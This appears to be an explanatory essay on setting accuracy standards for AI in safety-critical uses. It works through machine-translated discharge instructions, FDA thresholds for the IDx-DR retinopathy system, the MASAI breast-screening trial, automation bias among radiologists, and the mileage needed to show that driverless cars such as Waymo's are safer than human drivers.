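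Hospitals gave patients English sheets long before this rule, so it can't have caused the whole problem, but it could make the problem worse. The regulations also require language help to be "accurate and timely". But a hospital that hands out English can argue that it took reasonable steps, while one that hands out an unreviewed translation breaks a specific requirement, so a cautious lawyer would probably choose English.

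Much of the delay is avoidable. Of the 34 sheets in the Seattle study, 27 consisted of template text, which a translator can review once and the hospital can reuse for years. For sentences a doctor writes for one patient, Taira and colleagues recommend handing over the English text, having an interpreter go through it aloud by telephone, and asking the patient to repeat the instructions in their own words. Most American hospitals have telephone interpreters. The procedure catches misunderstandings immediately, although the patient still goes home with a sheet they can't read.

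### Three options for a Somali speaker

Suppose a Somali-speaking parent is taking a child home from the hospital, and the hospital has to choose between an instruction sheet in English, an unreviewed machine translation and a reviewed one. A wrong instruction can be worse than a missing one in this case, although a poor translation is often better than none.

This example assumes that a correctly translated section is worth $10 to the family and that a clinically important error does $20 of harm. These figures are invented, but the error rates below come from the Seattle study. An English sheet is worth nothing, assuming the family can't use it. A translated section is worth v − p(v + L) on average, which here is 10 − 30p dollars. The last column assumes that a reviewed translation is as good as a professional's.

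| Language | Unreviewed machine translation | Reviewed translation that arrives in time |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | $7.90 | $7.90 |
| Vietnamese | −$2.30 | $5.80 |
| Simplified Chinese | −$5.60 | $4.00 |
| Somali | −$17.60 | $6.10 |

For the Somali family, the unreviewed translation is much worse than the English sheet, and this doesn't depend on the exact figures. The machine would do better than nothing only if an error did less than 87 cents of harm, which is under a tenth of the benefit of a correct section. Scoring the English sheet at zero is generous, since a family that misses a warning to come back may suffer for it. But the English sheet would have to do $17.60 of harm per section, nearly as much as a mistranslation, to make the machine the better choice.

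A reviewed Somali translation is worth having even if it is often late. If only one in ten arrived in time and the others were worthless, the average value would still be 61 cents a section. But the hospital has to pay the reviewer out of that, and with errors in 92% of sections, the reviewer would have to retranslate most of the sheet. The hospital would do better to skip the machine and hire a Somali translator.

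Delay matters much more in Spanish. Even if review removed every error and raised the value of a section to $10, more than 79% of reviewed translations would have to arrive in time to beat the $7.90 value of an immediate machine translation. A hospital that could only get Spanish reviews back the next day would help more patients by handing out the machine translation at once, with the English text and a warning about possible errors, as Khoong and colleagues recommended. The federal rule doesn't allow this for critical text, however well the software does in Spanish.

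For Vietnamese, the choice depends on how much harm an error does. If an error does $20 of harm, the machine is slightly worse than nothing, but at $10 it would be worth $1.80 a section. Newer software may have lower error rates in all four languages, and a hospital could check by testing its own system in each language separately.

A parent with a smartphone can photograph the English sheet and run it through a free translation app. The family then still gets an unreviewed translation, and the hospital has no chance to read it or warn them about it.

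## Medical image reading: setting the required accuracy before the trial

The American rule on translated discharge sheets sets no minimum accuracy for the software. For software that looks for disease in medical images, a regulator can require a minimum accuracy and a trial to show that the software reaches it. Setting the minimum before the trial stops a company from deciding afterwards that its results are good enough. Cummings (2021), in *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings*, argued that impressive demonstrations are no substitute for testing, and that companies and regulators should agree on clear criteria before AI is released in fields such as medicine and transport.

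### Sensitivity and specificity

Overall accuracy says little about a screening test, because most people who take one are healthy. In breast screening, radiologists find cancer in roughly five women out of every 1,000. A program that called every breast X-ray normal would be right more than 99% of the time and would never find a cancer. Doctors therefore use two figures:

- Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the test flags.
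- Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom the test clears.

Many image-reading programs produce a score and flag patients who score above a chosen cut-off. A lower cut-off catches more disease but flags more healthy people, so sensitivity rises and specificity falls. The best cut-off depends on how serious each kind of error is.

### When to refer a patient

Let d be the probability that a patient has the disease, C_FN the cost of missing a case (a false negative) and C_FP the cost of a needless referral (a false positive). Sending the patient home has an expected loss of d × C_FN. Referring the patient has an expected loss of (1 − d) × C_FP, since a referral is only wasted if the patient is healthy. Referral is the better choice when

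d × C_FN > (1 − d) × C_FP, which rearranges to d > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

If a miss is 50 times as bad as a needless referral, the right-hand side is 1/51, so the doctor should refer anyone with more than about a 2% chance of disease. A patient just above that threshold is almost certainly healthy but should still be referred. If a miss is only ten times as bad, the threshold rises to about 9%.

The harm from a needless referral or a missed case depends on what happens next. A needless referral does less harm if it leads to an eye examination than if it leads to a biopsy. A missed case does less harm if the patient will take the test again before the disease causes lasting damage.

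### IDx-DR and its minimum accuracy

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina caused by diabetes. It can cause blindness, but doctors can treat it well if they find it early. In April 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised a system called IDx-DR to detect it. This was the first medical AI that the FDA allowed to make a diagnosis without a clinician also reading the images. A clinic worker photographs the patient's retinas, and the software returns either a referral to an eye care professional or a recommendation to retest in 12 months (American Academy of Ophthalmology, 2018).

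*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes the trial behind that decision. The company, IDx, discussed the acceptance threshold with the FDA before the trial. IDx-DR had to reach a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 82.5% for retinopathy that was more than mild. Because IDx paid for the trial, an outside firm locked the software before the trial began and kept the results from the company.

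The trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no previous diagnosis of retinopathy at ten primary care clinics in 2017. The clinic staff who took the pictures had never photographed an eye and received four hours of training. Expert photographers then took wider, three-dimensional pictures of the same eyes, along with a scan that shows swelling in the retina. Three specialists in Wisconsin graded the expert photographs without knowing what the software had found, and their majority verdict and the scans were used as the correct answer.

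For 819 people, the trial had both a grade from Wisconsin and a result from the software:

| | More than mild retinopathy | No or mild retinopathy |
|---|---|---|
| Software flagged | 173 | 65 |
| Software cleared | 25 | 556 |

The sensitivity was 87.4% (173 of 198), and the specificity was 89.5% (556 of 621). The trial had recruited extra patients with poorly controlled diabetes to get enough cases, and adjusting for this changed the figures to 87.2% and 90.7%.

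Both figures beat the minimum, but with only 198 cases, the true sensitivity could have been as low as about 82%. The statistical test that the trial had to pass was also less strict than the minimum, because it only had to rule out a sensitivity below 75% and a specificity below 77.5%. So the trial gave strong evidence that IDx-DR finds more than 75% of cases, but not that it finds more than 85%. Showing that it finds more than 85% with 95% confidence, at the same observed rate, would have taken more than 700 cases. Even so, a few hundred cases can test a threshold like this, whereas a car's fatal errors are so rare that measuring them takes an enormous amount of driving.

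Another 40 patients lacked a complete grade from Wisconsin, and if the software had been wrong about all of them, its sensitivity would have been 80.7%. The software couldn't read the pictures of 33 more, ten of whom had the disease. According to the FDA's summary, in Innolitics' *IDx-DR* (2018), clinics should immediately retest or refer these patients. A clinic that did neither would in effect find only 173 of 208 cases, or 83%.

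An almost identical version of the software had found 97% of cases in a laboratory dataset. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the drop to the novice photographers, the more demanding comparison and a less selective choice of patients. A threshold of 85% therefore means much less if a company can meet it with good archive photographs.

### What a negative result is worth

Of the 581 people whom IDx-DR cleared, 25 (4.3%) had the disease. If a miss were 50 times as bad as a needless referral, the 2% rule would require the clinic to refer all 581 too, and there would be no reason to use the software. Clearing them makes sense only if a miss is less than about 22 times as bad as a needless referral. That limit would be somewhat higher in an ordinary clinic, where fewer patients have the disease.

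Most of the misses can reasonably be given less weight, because cleared patients should be tested again in a year and most of the people the software missed had disease that did not yet threaten their sight. Based on the photographs alone, 38 people had sight-threatening disease, and the software missed one of them. With retinal scans included, it missed four out of 51. A cleared patient therefore had less than a 1% chance of sight-threatening disease, and could still be sent home even if those misses were given much more weight.

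The case for IDx-DR also depends on how well people do the job. Abràmoff and colleagues cite three earlier studies in which ophthalmologists who examined patients' eyes directly found 33%, 34% and 73% of cases. These doctors saw different patients under different conditions, so their results are not a proper human benchmark, and the wide range suggests that conditions matter a great deal. Still, IDx-DR's miss rate of one case in eight looks much less alarming when compared with any of these results.

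For many patients, the alternative to the software is no examination, because fewer than half of people with diabetes have their eyes checked as often as they should. If 50 out of 100 people with retinopathy see an ophthalmologist who finds 73% of cases, 36 or 37 get a diagnosis. If 80 take the software's test during an ordinary doctor's visit, about 70 get one. The 80 is a guess, but under these assumptions software that found only half the cases would still diagnose 40 people, more than the ophthalmologist would.

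This argument is weaker if a negative result persuades people to skip a full eye examination. The software checks only for diabetic retinopathy. In the trial, it didn't flag six of the 11 people with an enlarged optic cup, which can be a sign of glaucoma. The FDA warns patients not to rely on the software for any other disease.

### IDx-DR since 2018

The maker, now called Digital Diagnostics, has renamed the system LumineticsCore, according to *Determinants for scalable adoption of autonomous AI*. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* states that the company reports use in more than 1,000 clinics and accepts legal liability for the diagnosis by contract. That liability gives the company a reason to include L, the loss from an error, in its own accounts. There is also good evidence that testing at the clinic reaches more people. In the randomised ACCESS trial, described in *Active Learning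 Under Expert-Budget Constraints*, autonomous AI raised the share of young people with diabetes who completed screening to 100%.

The number of clinics and completed tests doesn't show how many cases the software misses in everyday use. The FDA cleared an updated version in 2022 with a sensitivity of 87.69% and a specificity of 90.07%, but Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3* (2022) shows that these figures came from a reanalysis of the original trial data. The company has since recruited new patients at eight clinics to test a version with a cheaper handheld camera, which takes one picture per eye instead of two, according to *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system*.

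A competing system had to meet a different standard. Innolitics' *AEYE-DS* (2022) lists minimums of 82% for sensitivity and 87% for specificity, and results of 93% and 91.4% in a trial of 531 people. Suppose 1,000 people take each test and 200 have the disease. A system that only just met IDx-DR's minimums would miss 30 cases and needlessly refer 140 people, while one that only just met AEYE-DS's would miss 36 and needlessly refer 104. The second standard allows six more misses but 36 fewer needless referrals, so it is stricter only if a miss is less than six times as bad as a needless referral. AEYE-DS has been tested further since. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by employees of the system's maker, reports on three trials with over 1,200 patients in all.

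### Sharing the work in breast screening

Breast screening programmes have used AI more cautiously, alongside radiologists. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read each mammogram, or breast X-ray, which is a heavy workload for countries short of radiologists. The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether AI could pick out the mammograms that need a second reader.

In the trial described in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, a program called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10, with roughly a tenth of mammograms at each score. One radiologist read those with scores from 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. For scores of 8 and above, the program also marked suspicious areas, but the radiologist first looked at the image without the marks. In the comparison group, two radiologists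 read every mammogram without AI.

Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to the two groups. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, reported what the screening found, and Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, added the final results after two years of follow-up:

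| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Screening in the AI group needed 44% fewer readings, yet it found 29% more cancers and caused almost the same number of false alarms. The trial's main measure was interval cancers, because they tend to be more aggressive than cancers found at screening. These are cancers that screening did not find and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years.

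The researchers decided in advance that the AI method could cause up to 20% more interval cancers and still count as no worse than two radiologists. They chose this margin with the reduced workload in mind. At the rate in the comparison group, it would allow about 35 extra interval cancers per 100,000 women. The AI method saved about 92,000 readings per 100,000 women, so the margin allowed at most one extra interval cancer for every 2,600 readings saved, although the researchers did not express it this way.

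The AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers, but chance could easily explain the difference. The true effect could be anywhere from 35% fewer to 18% more. Because 18% is just inside the 20% margin, the trial showed that the AI method was not unacceptably worse. It didn't show that AI prevents interval cancers, although ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), an article supplied by the journal that published the trial, says it does. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, correctly calls the reduction nonsignificant.

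An earlier safety check was much less demanding. After 80,000 women had joined, screening with AI had to find more than three cancers per 1,000 women. It found 6.1, compared with 5.1 for two radiologists. A method that found only 3.1 would have passed despite finding about 40% fewer cancers than the two radiologists.

Some cancers found at screening would never have made the woman ill, so finding more isn't always a benefit. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. The next screening might have found many of the others anyway, and finding them sooner could help. Hernström and colleagues report that most of the extra invasive cancers were small and had not spread to the lymph nodes. But any harmless cancers found at screening would have inflated the sensitivity figure. In the extreme case where all 65 extra cancers in the AI group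 (420 in total against 355) were harmless, leaving them out would lower its sensitivity from 80.5% to about 77%. Later screening rounds should help show whether the extra cancers were harmless or were found earlier.

The trial also took place in one country, with one make of X-ray machine and mostly experienced radiologists, and the researchers had no data on race or ethnicity. Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a breast radiologist in Barcelona, listed these limits in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026), but he considered the evidence stronger than that from earlier technical studies. Many Swedish regions have already started using AI in screening, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

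Hospitals that adopt the method may use newer software than the trial did. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared two versions of the program on past Norwegian mammograms. The newer one gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found, up from 87.1%, but the share stayed at about 45% for interval cancers, which the radiologists had not found.

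### When readers follow wrong advice

Breast screening with AI meets the first of Brooks's two conditions because a person stays in the loop. That person is a useful safeguard only if they notice the machine's mistakes. People tend to trust an automated system's advice even when they have evidence against it, a habit known as automation bias.

*Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes an experiment in which radiologists rated mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of suspicion for breast images, with suggestions from a computer, some of them deliberately wrong. When the suggestion was correct, the radiologists were correct about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, 24.8% among moderately experienced ones and 45.5% among very experienced ones.

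Those figures imply that adding a human reader can make a good machine's results less accurate. Suppose a machine is right in 90% of cases. An inexperienced reader using it would be right in 80% of those cases and 19.8% of the rest, or 74% overall. A very experienced reader would reach about 77%. Both would correct some of the machine's errors but would change more of its correct answers to wrong ones. These are rough estimates, because the wrong suggestions were planted and a real machine's mistakes may be easier or harder to spot. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a statement by five radiology societies, also questions whether combining a reader with AI always improves accuracy, and warns that readers can reject good advice.

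Experience gave more protection in a smaller experiment with brain scans. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery, in 20 scans with and without AI. When the AI marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 without AI. The number fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced ones. With so few readers, one or two unusually stubborn experts could explain the last result.

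The readings without AI matter in that design because inexperienced readers were already suspicious of 11 of 30 scans before they saw any advice. The AI can therefore account for only about 12 of the 23 suspicious ratings they gave afterwards. A more recent simulation with radiology trainees, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, counted an answer as automation bias if it matched the AI's wrong suggestion. By that definition alone, a trainee who would have made the same mistake unaided also counts as biased.

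Warnings may not help much. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* also reports that clinicians reading chest X-rays followed wrong advice even after researchers told them the system was unreliable. In pathology, AI improved overall performance but misled readers on hard cases, where a second opinion matters most.

MASAI doesn't show how often its radiologists followed wrong advice, but its results include the effects of any who did. They knew the risk score of every mammogram they read, so a low score could have made them less careful. Even if it did, interval cancers stayed within the margin. Lång and colleagues had radiologists look at each image before seeing the software's marks, and only those with more than two years' experience could read alone. A hospital that drops these precautions, or uses less accurate software, can't assume it will get the same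 results. A trial of the radiologist and the software together is therefore more useful than one that measures the software alone and relies on the radiologist to catch its errors.

### The dispute over replacing radiologists

In 2016, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should "stop training radiologists now" because deep learning would obviously do better within five years. Marcus replied in his 2022 Nautilus article that AI had not replaced a single radiologist. Hinton was wrong about the date, but AI has since begun to take over some of the readings. In 2023, Fredrik Strand of the Karolinska Institute in Stockholm told AuntMinnie that AI could now "assist and replace radiologist reads" in breast screening, after his team found AI alone comparable to two radiologists. But Jessie Gommers, the first author of MASAI's final results, told ecancer that the trial doesn't support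 replacing health professionals, since at least one radiologist still reads each mammogram, though AI could free radiologists for other work. *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial* (Yesil, 2026) describes a British trial with 700,000 women at 30 sites that is now testing whether software can replace the second reader, while the first remains a radiologist.

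## Driverless cars: how much safer than a person is enough

A radiologist can overrule screening software before anyone acts on its advice, but a driverless taxi has nobody at the wheel to correct it. If it misjudges a gap in traffic, the passengers can't do much. The taxi's maker therefore has to show that it is safe enough before it drives alone, and people disagree about how safe that is.

The least demanding benchmark usually proposed is the average driver. By the break-even rule, a driverless taxi that costs the same as an ordinary one only has to match the human benchmark. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) reports 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles driven in the United States in 2013.

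That average includes people who drive drunk or half asleep, so others ask for a car as safe as a careful driver. Kalra and Paddock report that 41% of fatal crashes involved alcohol, 10% distraction and 2.5% fatigue. Removing all of these crashes would lower the rate to about 0.51. The rate for a sober, alert driver is probably higher, because some crashes involve two of these factors and some would have happened anyway. Still, a careful driver may be nearly twice as safe as the average.

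Many people want driverless cars to be several times safer than human drivers, and some want them to be nearly perfect, which researchers have taken to mean about 90% safer. The choice of standard affects how many people die while developers improve the cars, and whether anyone can check that a car meets the standard.

### How many miles it takes

Suppose a fleet kills people at a rate of F per mile. The chance that it drives n miles without a death is (1 − F)^n, or very nearly e^(−Fn). If that chance is only 5%, a death-free run of n miles is good evidence that the true rate is below F. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and solving for n gives

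n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − F) ≈ 3 / F.

For the average driver, F is 1.09 in 100 million, and n comes to 275 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculate that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Stricter standards need more miles:

| Standard | Deaths per 100 million miles | Death-free miles needed |
|---|---|---|
| Average driver | 1.09 | 275 million |
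| Sober, alert driver (rough estimate) | 0.51 | 590 million |
| Five times as safe as average | 0.22 | 1.4 billion |
| Ten times as safe as average | 0.11 | 2.7 billion |

These are minimums, because even a very safe fleet will eventually be in a fatal crash. After one death, the fleet needs 435 million miles to show that it matches the average driver, and after two it needs 578 million. A fleet twice as safe as people has only a 22% chance of passing the 275-million-mile test, which requires driving that distance without a death.

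Proving that a car is better than people usually takes far more driving than that, because the number of deaths varies by chance. Over a billion miles, average drivers would cause about 11 deaths and a fleet 20% safer would cause about nine. Luck alone can easily move either number by three. Over 11 billion miles, the expected numbers are about 120 and 96, and chance no longer hides the difference so easily. Kalra and Paddock use the formula

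n = λ × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (H − λ))²,

where H is the human death rate and λ is the fleet's. The 1.645 sets the confidence at 95%, and the 0.842 gives the test an 80% chance of succeeding if the fleet really is that safe. The gap between the two rates is squared, so halving the improvement roughly quadruples the driving.

| Fleet's true death rate | Miles needed to show that it is safer than people |
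|---|---|
| 5% below people's | 215 billion |
| 20% below | 11 billion |
| 50% below | 1.8 billion |
| 80% below | 580 million |

The first two figures are Kalra and Paddock's. The other two come from an exact calculation, because Kalra and Paddock's formula is unreliable when the expected number of deaths is small.

It is therefore almost impossible to prove a modest improvement in safety by test driving, though a large one can be proved slowly. Aircraft makers face the same difficulty because their target failure rates are too low for any test programme to confirm. Injuries are easier to study because they are about 70 times as common as deaths. Kalra and Paddock estimated that it would take 161 million miles of driving to show a 20% improvement in reported injuries. They concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" and would also need simulations, staged hazards and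 pilot schemes, with rules that regulators could change as evidence came in.

### The case for not waiting

While regulators wait for better cars, people keep dying in crashes that human drivers cause. *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), from the American research organisation RAND, describes a study in which Nidhi Kalra and David Groves modelled 500 possible futures. In one, Americans can buy driverless cars from 2020 that are 10% safer than the average driver. By 2035 the cars are about 90% safer, and after 40 years they cover 80% of all miles, saving 1.1 million lives by 2070. In another, regulators hold the cars back until 2040, when they are nearly perfect. Because buyers trust them more, the cars reach 80% of miles in 30 years, but they save 580,000 lives by 2070.

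The full report, *The Enemy of Good*, compares releasing the cars when they are 10% safer than human drivers with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. Kalra and Groves found no conditions in which waiting led to fewer deaths in the long term. In the short term, early release led to fewer deaths in nearly all conditions, according to passages quoted in Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*.

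About 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016. As a rough estimate, cars that are 10% safer than human drivers and drive 10% of all miles would save 370 lives a year, while cars that are 90% safer and drive 80% of all miles would save about 26,600. Most of the benefit of releasing driverless cars early therefore comes from reaching the larger savings sooner, since few lives are saved in the first years.

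This also means that a mistake at the start does relatively little harm, as long as the cars improve. If the first models were 10% more dangerous than people, they would cause 370 extra deaths a year at the same share of miles. But the people who died would not be the ones safer cars saved decades later, and many of them would be pedestrians or other drivers who had never agreed to take part.

*RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) states that the model does not predict how quickly people will adopt driverless cars or how quickly the cars will improve. The model's results depend on the user's assumptions about both, and about the growth in driving, the progress of ordinary cars and how much owners can upgrade cars they already own. RAND's argument relies especially on the idea that driverless cars improve faster once many people use them. If developers could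 improve them just as fast with simulations and small test fleets, early release would save fewer extra lives.

Regulators would also have trouble applying the 10% standard. By the formula above, confirming that a fleet is 10% safer than people would take about 51 billion miles of driving. Americans drive that far in about six days, so regulators could get the evidence quickly once everyone had the cars, but they could get hardly any of it beforehand. Kalra raised the problem herself and said researchers still needed a way to tell when a car had reached a given level of safety.

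Critics doubted that the promised improvement would come. Harvey Rosenfield, founder of the American campaign group Consumer Watchdog, called it "simply speculation" and warned of new dangers while driverless and ordinary cars shared the road, according to the group's *Self-Driving Cars Could Save Lives Even Before They’re Perfected, Report Says*. Kalra accepted that a public backlash after one crash could stop the whole industry and lead to the most deaths. She thought the right standard was probably somewhere between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. RAND disclosed that her spouse was president of a company developing driverless vehicles, and said he had no influence on the report.

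Companies released small fleets of taxis and expanded them city by city, rather than following either of the two scenarios. This limits the harm if a car turns out to be worse than expected. The largest American operator, Waymo, had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver by the end of June 2026. If its cars had been twice as deadly as the national average, there would have been about six deaths over those miles. That would have been terrible, but a regulator could have stopped the service long before the cars covered 80% of the country's miles.

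### Britain's "careful and competent" driver

British law holds driverless cars to a higher standard than the average driver. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write a statement of safety principles with two aims. According to National Law Review's *UK Government Opens Consultation on Draft Safety Principles for Automated Vehicles*, authorised vehicles must be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and the roads must be safer with them than without them. The Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* describes "careful and competent" as the existing legal benchmark for human drivers. The lawyers Clinch and Chamberlayne point out in *Stewarts Responds To Department For Transport* that this is stricter than the average, because an average driver may be tired or distracted.

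The draft statement contains ten principles, such as obeying traffic law, anticipating hazards and making way for emergency services. The transport secretary must consider them when authorising a vehicle and must assess the whole fleet's performance every year, according to Mondaq's *UK Government Consults On Safety Principles For Automated Vehicles*.

The principles describe behaviour and set no maximum crash rate, a choice the trade body techUK supports in *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*. This makes sense before a car goes on sale, because an examiner can send a dummy pedestrian into the road and see whether the car brakes, but nobody can stage 590 million miles of driving. However, a principle doesn't tell the examiner how many times in 10,000 the car may fail to brake. By contrast, the FDA set a minimum score for the eye-disease system IDx-DR, so its makers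 could clearly fail. Without such a threshold, a carmaker whose vehicle hits the dummy once could argue that careful drivers sometimes make mistakes too.

The government published the draft on 17 June 2026 and took comments until 9 September. In October it was still preparing to analyse the responses. Parliament must approve the final version. The government aims to have the whole system working in 2027, according to Mondaq's *A Guide For Businesses Considering Self-driving Fleets*. Anthony Gold's *Who Is Liable When A Robotaxi Crashes In Britain?* (2026) explains that passengers in London have been able to book AI-driven taxis from Uber and the British company Wayve since 3 September 2026, with a licensed safety driver behind the wheel. Because of that driver, the taxis show little about whether a car can meet the new standard alone.

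### What Waymo's record shows

The best evidence about driverless cars comes from five American urban areas: Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo publishes its crash rates there alongside an estimate for human drivers on the same kinds of road. The figures below cover 271.3 million miles up to June 2026 and include crashes that other people caused.

| Kind of crash | Waymo, per million miles | People, per million miles | Difference |
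|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| An airbag opens in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

The last row means Waymo's cars were in about three crashes with a serious injury or death, while people driving the same distance would have been in about 58. Three is a small number, but the difference is too large to be luck. If the estimate for human drivers is right, the true reduction is very probably between 85% and 99%.

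The record is much weaker evidence about deaths alone. Waymo does not report them separately, because it has not driven far enough for a statistically reliable comparison. At the national rate, 271.3 million miles of driving would result in about three deaths. Even with no deaths, that distance would fall just short of the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated were needed, and a single death would raise the requirement to 435 million. Waymo counts fatal crashes in the serious category, but it leaves out a crash until it has the police report.

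Waymo also cites a simulation of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. That supports the idea that the software would prevent many deaths, but a simulation built from human drivers' crashes can't include fatal mistakes that only a computer would make.

The size of Waymo's advantage depends on the human benchmark. Waymo estimates that people have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Comparing Waymo's rate of 0.67 with Kalra and Paddock's national figure of 0.77 reported injuries per million miles would understate its advantage, because the national figure includes motorways and quiet country roads and counts injured people, while Waymo counts vehicles in injury crashes on city streets. Waymo also adjusts its benchmark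 towards the districts where its cars drive most.

Another adjustment raises the human rate to account for the 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without it, the human rate would be about 2.6 and Waymo's reduction would shrink from 82% to 74%. The exact percentage is therefore debatable, but this adjustment alone can't explain the gap between Waymo and human drivers.

### A check by the insurers' institute

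In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, reported in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than people in four cities. Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles and people had 4.06, according to Collision Repair Mag's *Autonomous Advancement*.

The crash reports dated from 2021 to 2024, when companies had to report far smaller bumps than most drivers would report to the police. To make the records comparable, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read the description of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it. Only 22% met that standard, which left 64 driverless Waymo crashes over about 50 million miles. Such judgements can be wrong, but even if the researchers had missed as many crashes as they counted,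 Waymo's crash rate would still have been 37% lower than that of human drivers.

The results varied widely between cities. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than people's in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, based on a small sample. The rate of injury crashes was 81% lower overall, close to Waymo's own figure of 82%. The agreement is reassuring, but the two analyses are not fully independent, since both rely on Waymo's mileage data and on crash reports that Waymo wrote.

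Teoh and colleagues also found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often. This helps explain why nearly half of the injury crashes in Waymo's data are rear-end collisions. A careful car can stop causing most crashes quite quickly, but people who follow too closely can still hit it.

The institute's president, David Harkey, said the cars were safer than human drivers "on a limited scale", but that the federal reporting system wasn't good enough to monitor a large expansion. Waymo voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage. Other companies don't have to publish theirs and mostly don't, so outsiders can't calculate how often those companies' cars crash.

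### Why a better average may not be enough

Philip Koopman, an American safety engineer and one of the industry's best-known critics, thinks driverless cars must be safer than the average driver, but that this isn't enough. In his 2022 book *How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, he argues that a company should also avoid shifting risk onto vulnerable people, and that negligent driving is still negligent when a computer does it. A human driver who runs a red light can't avoid a fine by pointing to years of safe driving.

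An average can hide a transfer of risk from one group to another. Suppose human drivers in a city kill 80 people in cars and 20 pedestrians a year. If driverless cars killed 30 people in cars and 40 pedestrians over the same distance, total deaths would fall by 30% but pedestrian deaths would double. Under the sixth British principle, vehicles should avoid a disproportionate increase in risk to any group.

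So far, Waymo's figures show the opposite of such a transfer. Its cars were in seven crashes that injured a pedestrian, compared with the 93 its benchmark predicts, and nine that injured a cyclist, compared with a predicted 65. They resolve Koopman's concern about injuries in the places where Waymo has driven, but they can't show who will bear the risk elsewhere or which road users will die in crashes.

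His objection about negligence is harder to answer with averages. In December 2025, Waymo recalled its software because its cars had repeatedly driven past stopped school buses, which is illegal in the US while children are getting on or off. The error was systematic, and would be unacceptable even if it never injured a child. A careful and competent driver would have stopped, so under the British standard this would probably be a failure even if the cars had an excellent crash rate. However, one software update can correct a fault like this in every car, while thousands of human drivers will keep passing school buses.

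Some critics point out that Waymo's cars often drive with nobody inside to be hurt. Waymo replies that airbags open even in an empty car, and that its reduction in airbag crashes is just as large as its reduction in injury crashes. This is a good answer, although empty cars probably still account for a small part of the reduction in injury crashes.

Waymo also compares its cars with all drivers, in vehicles of every age, but someone choosing between a new car and a driverless taxi would want a comparison with new cars. Waymo cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, done with the insurer Swiss Re, in which its cars had 90% fewer injury claims than the newest human-driven vehicles and 92% fewer than all human-driven vehicles. Newer vehicle technology therefore explains little of the difference. There are no equally good figures for sober, attentive drivers, because nobody records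 how many miles they drive.

Waymo's total mileage also combines many versions of its software, so it may not reveal that a new version is less safe. If an update doubled the rate of injury crashes, the expected number over the next five million miles would rise from about three to about seven, an increase that chance alone can sometimes produce. The rate across all 271.3 million miles would hardly change. A good record is evidence about the software that produced it, so someone still has to test each new version before release. Waymo says it does this, and presents its crash data only as a check afterwards.

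Safer cars could cause more crashes in total if they led to enough extra driving. By Waymo's figures, every million miles that replace human driving prevent 3.1 injury crashes, and every million additional miles add 0.67. Total crashes would rise only if each replaced mile came with more than 4.6 additional ones. That is unlikely for taxis that mostly replace other taxis, but more likely for cars that mainly attract people from trains.

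### What the public demands

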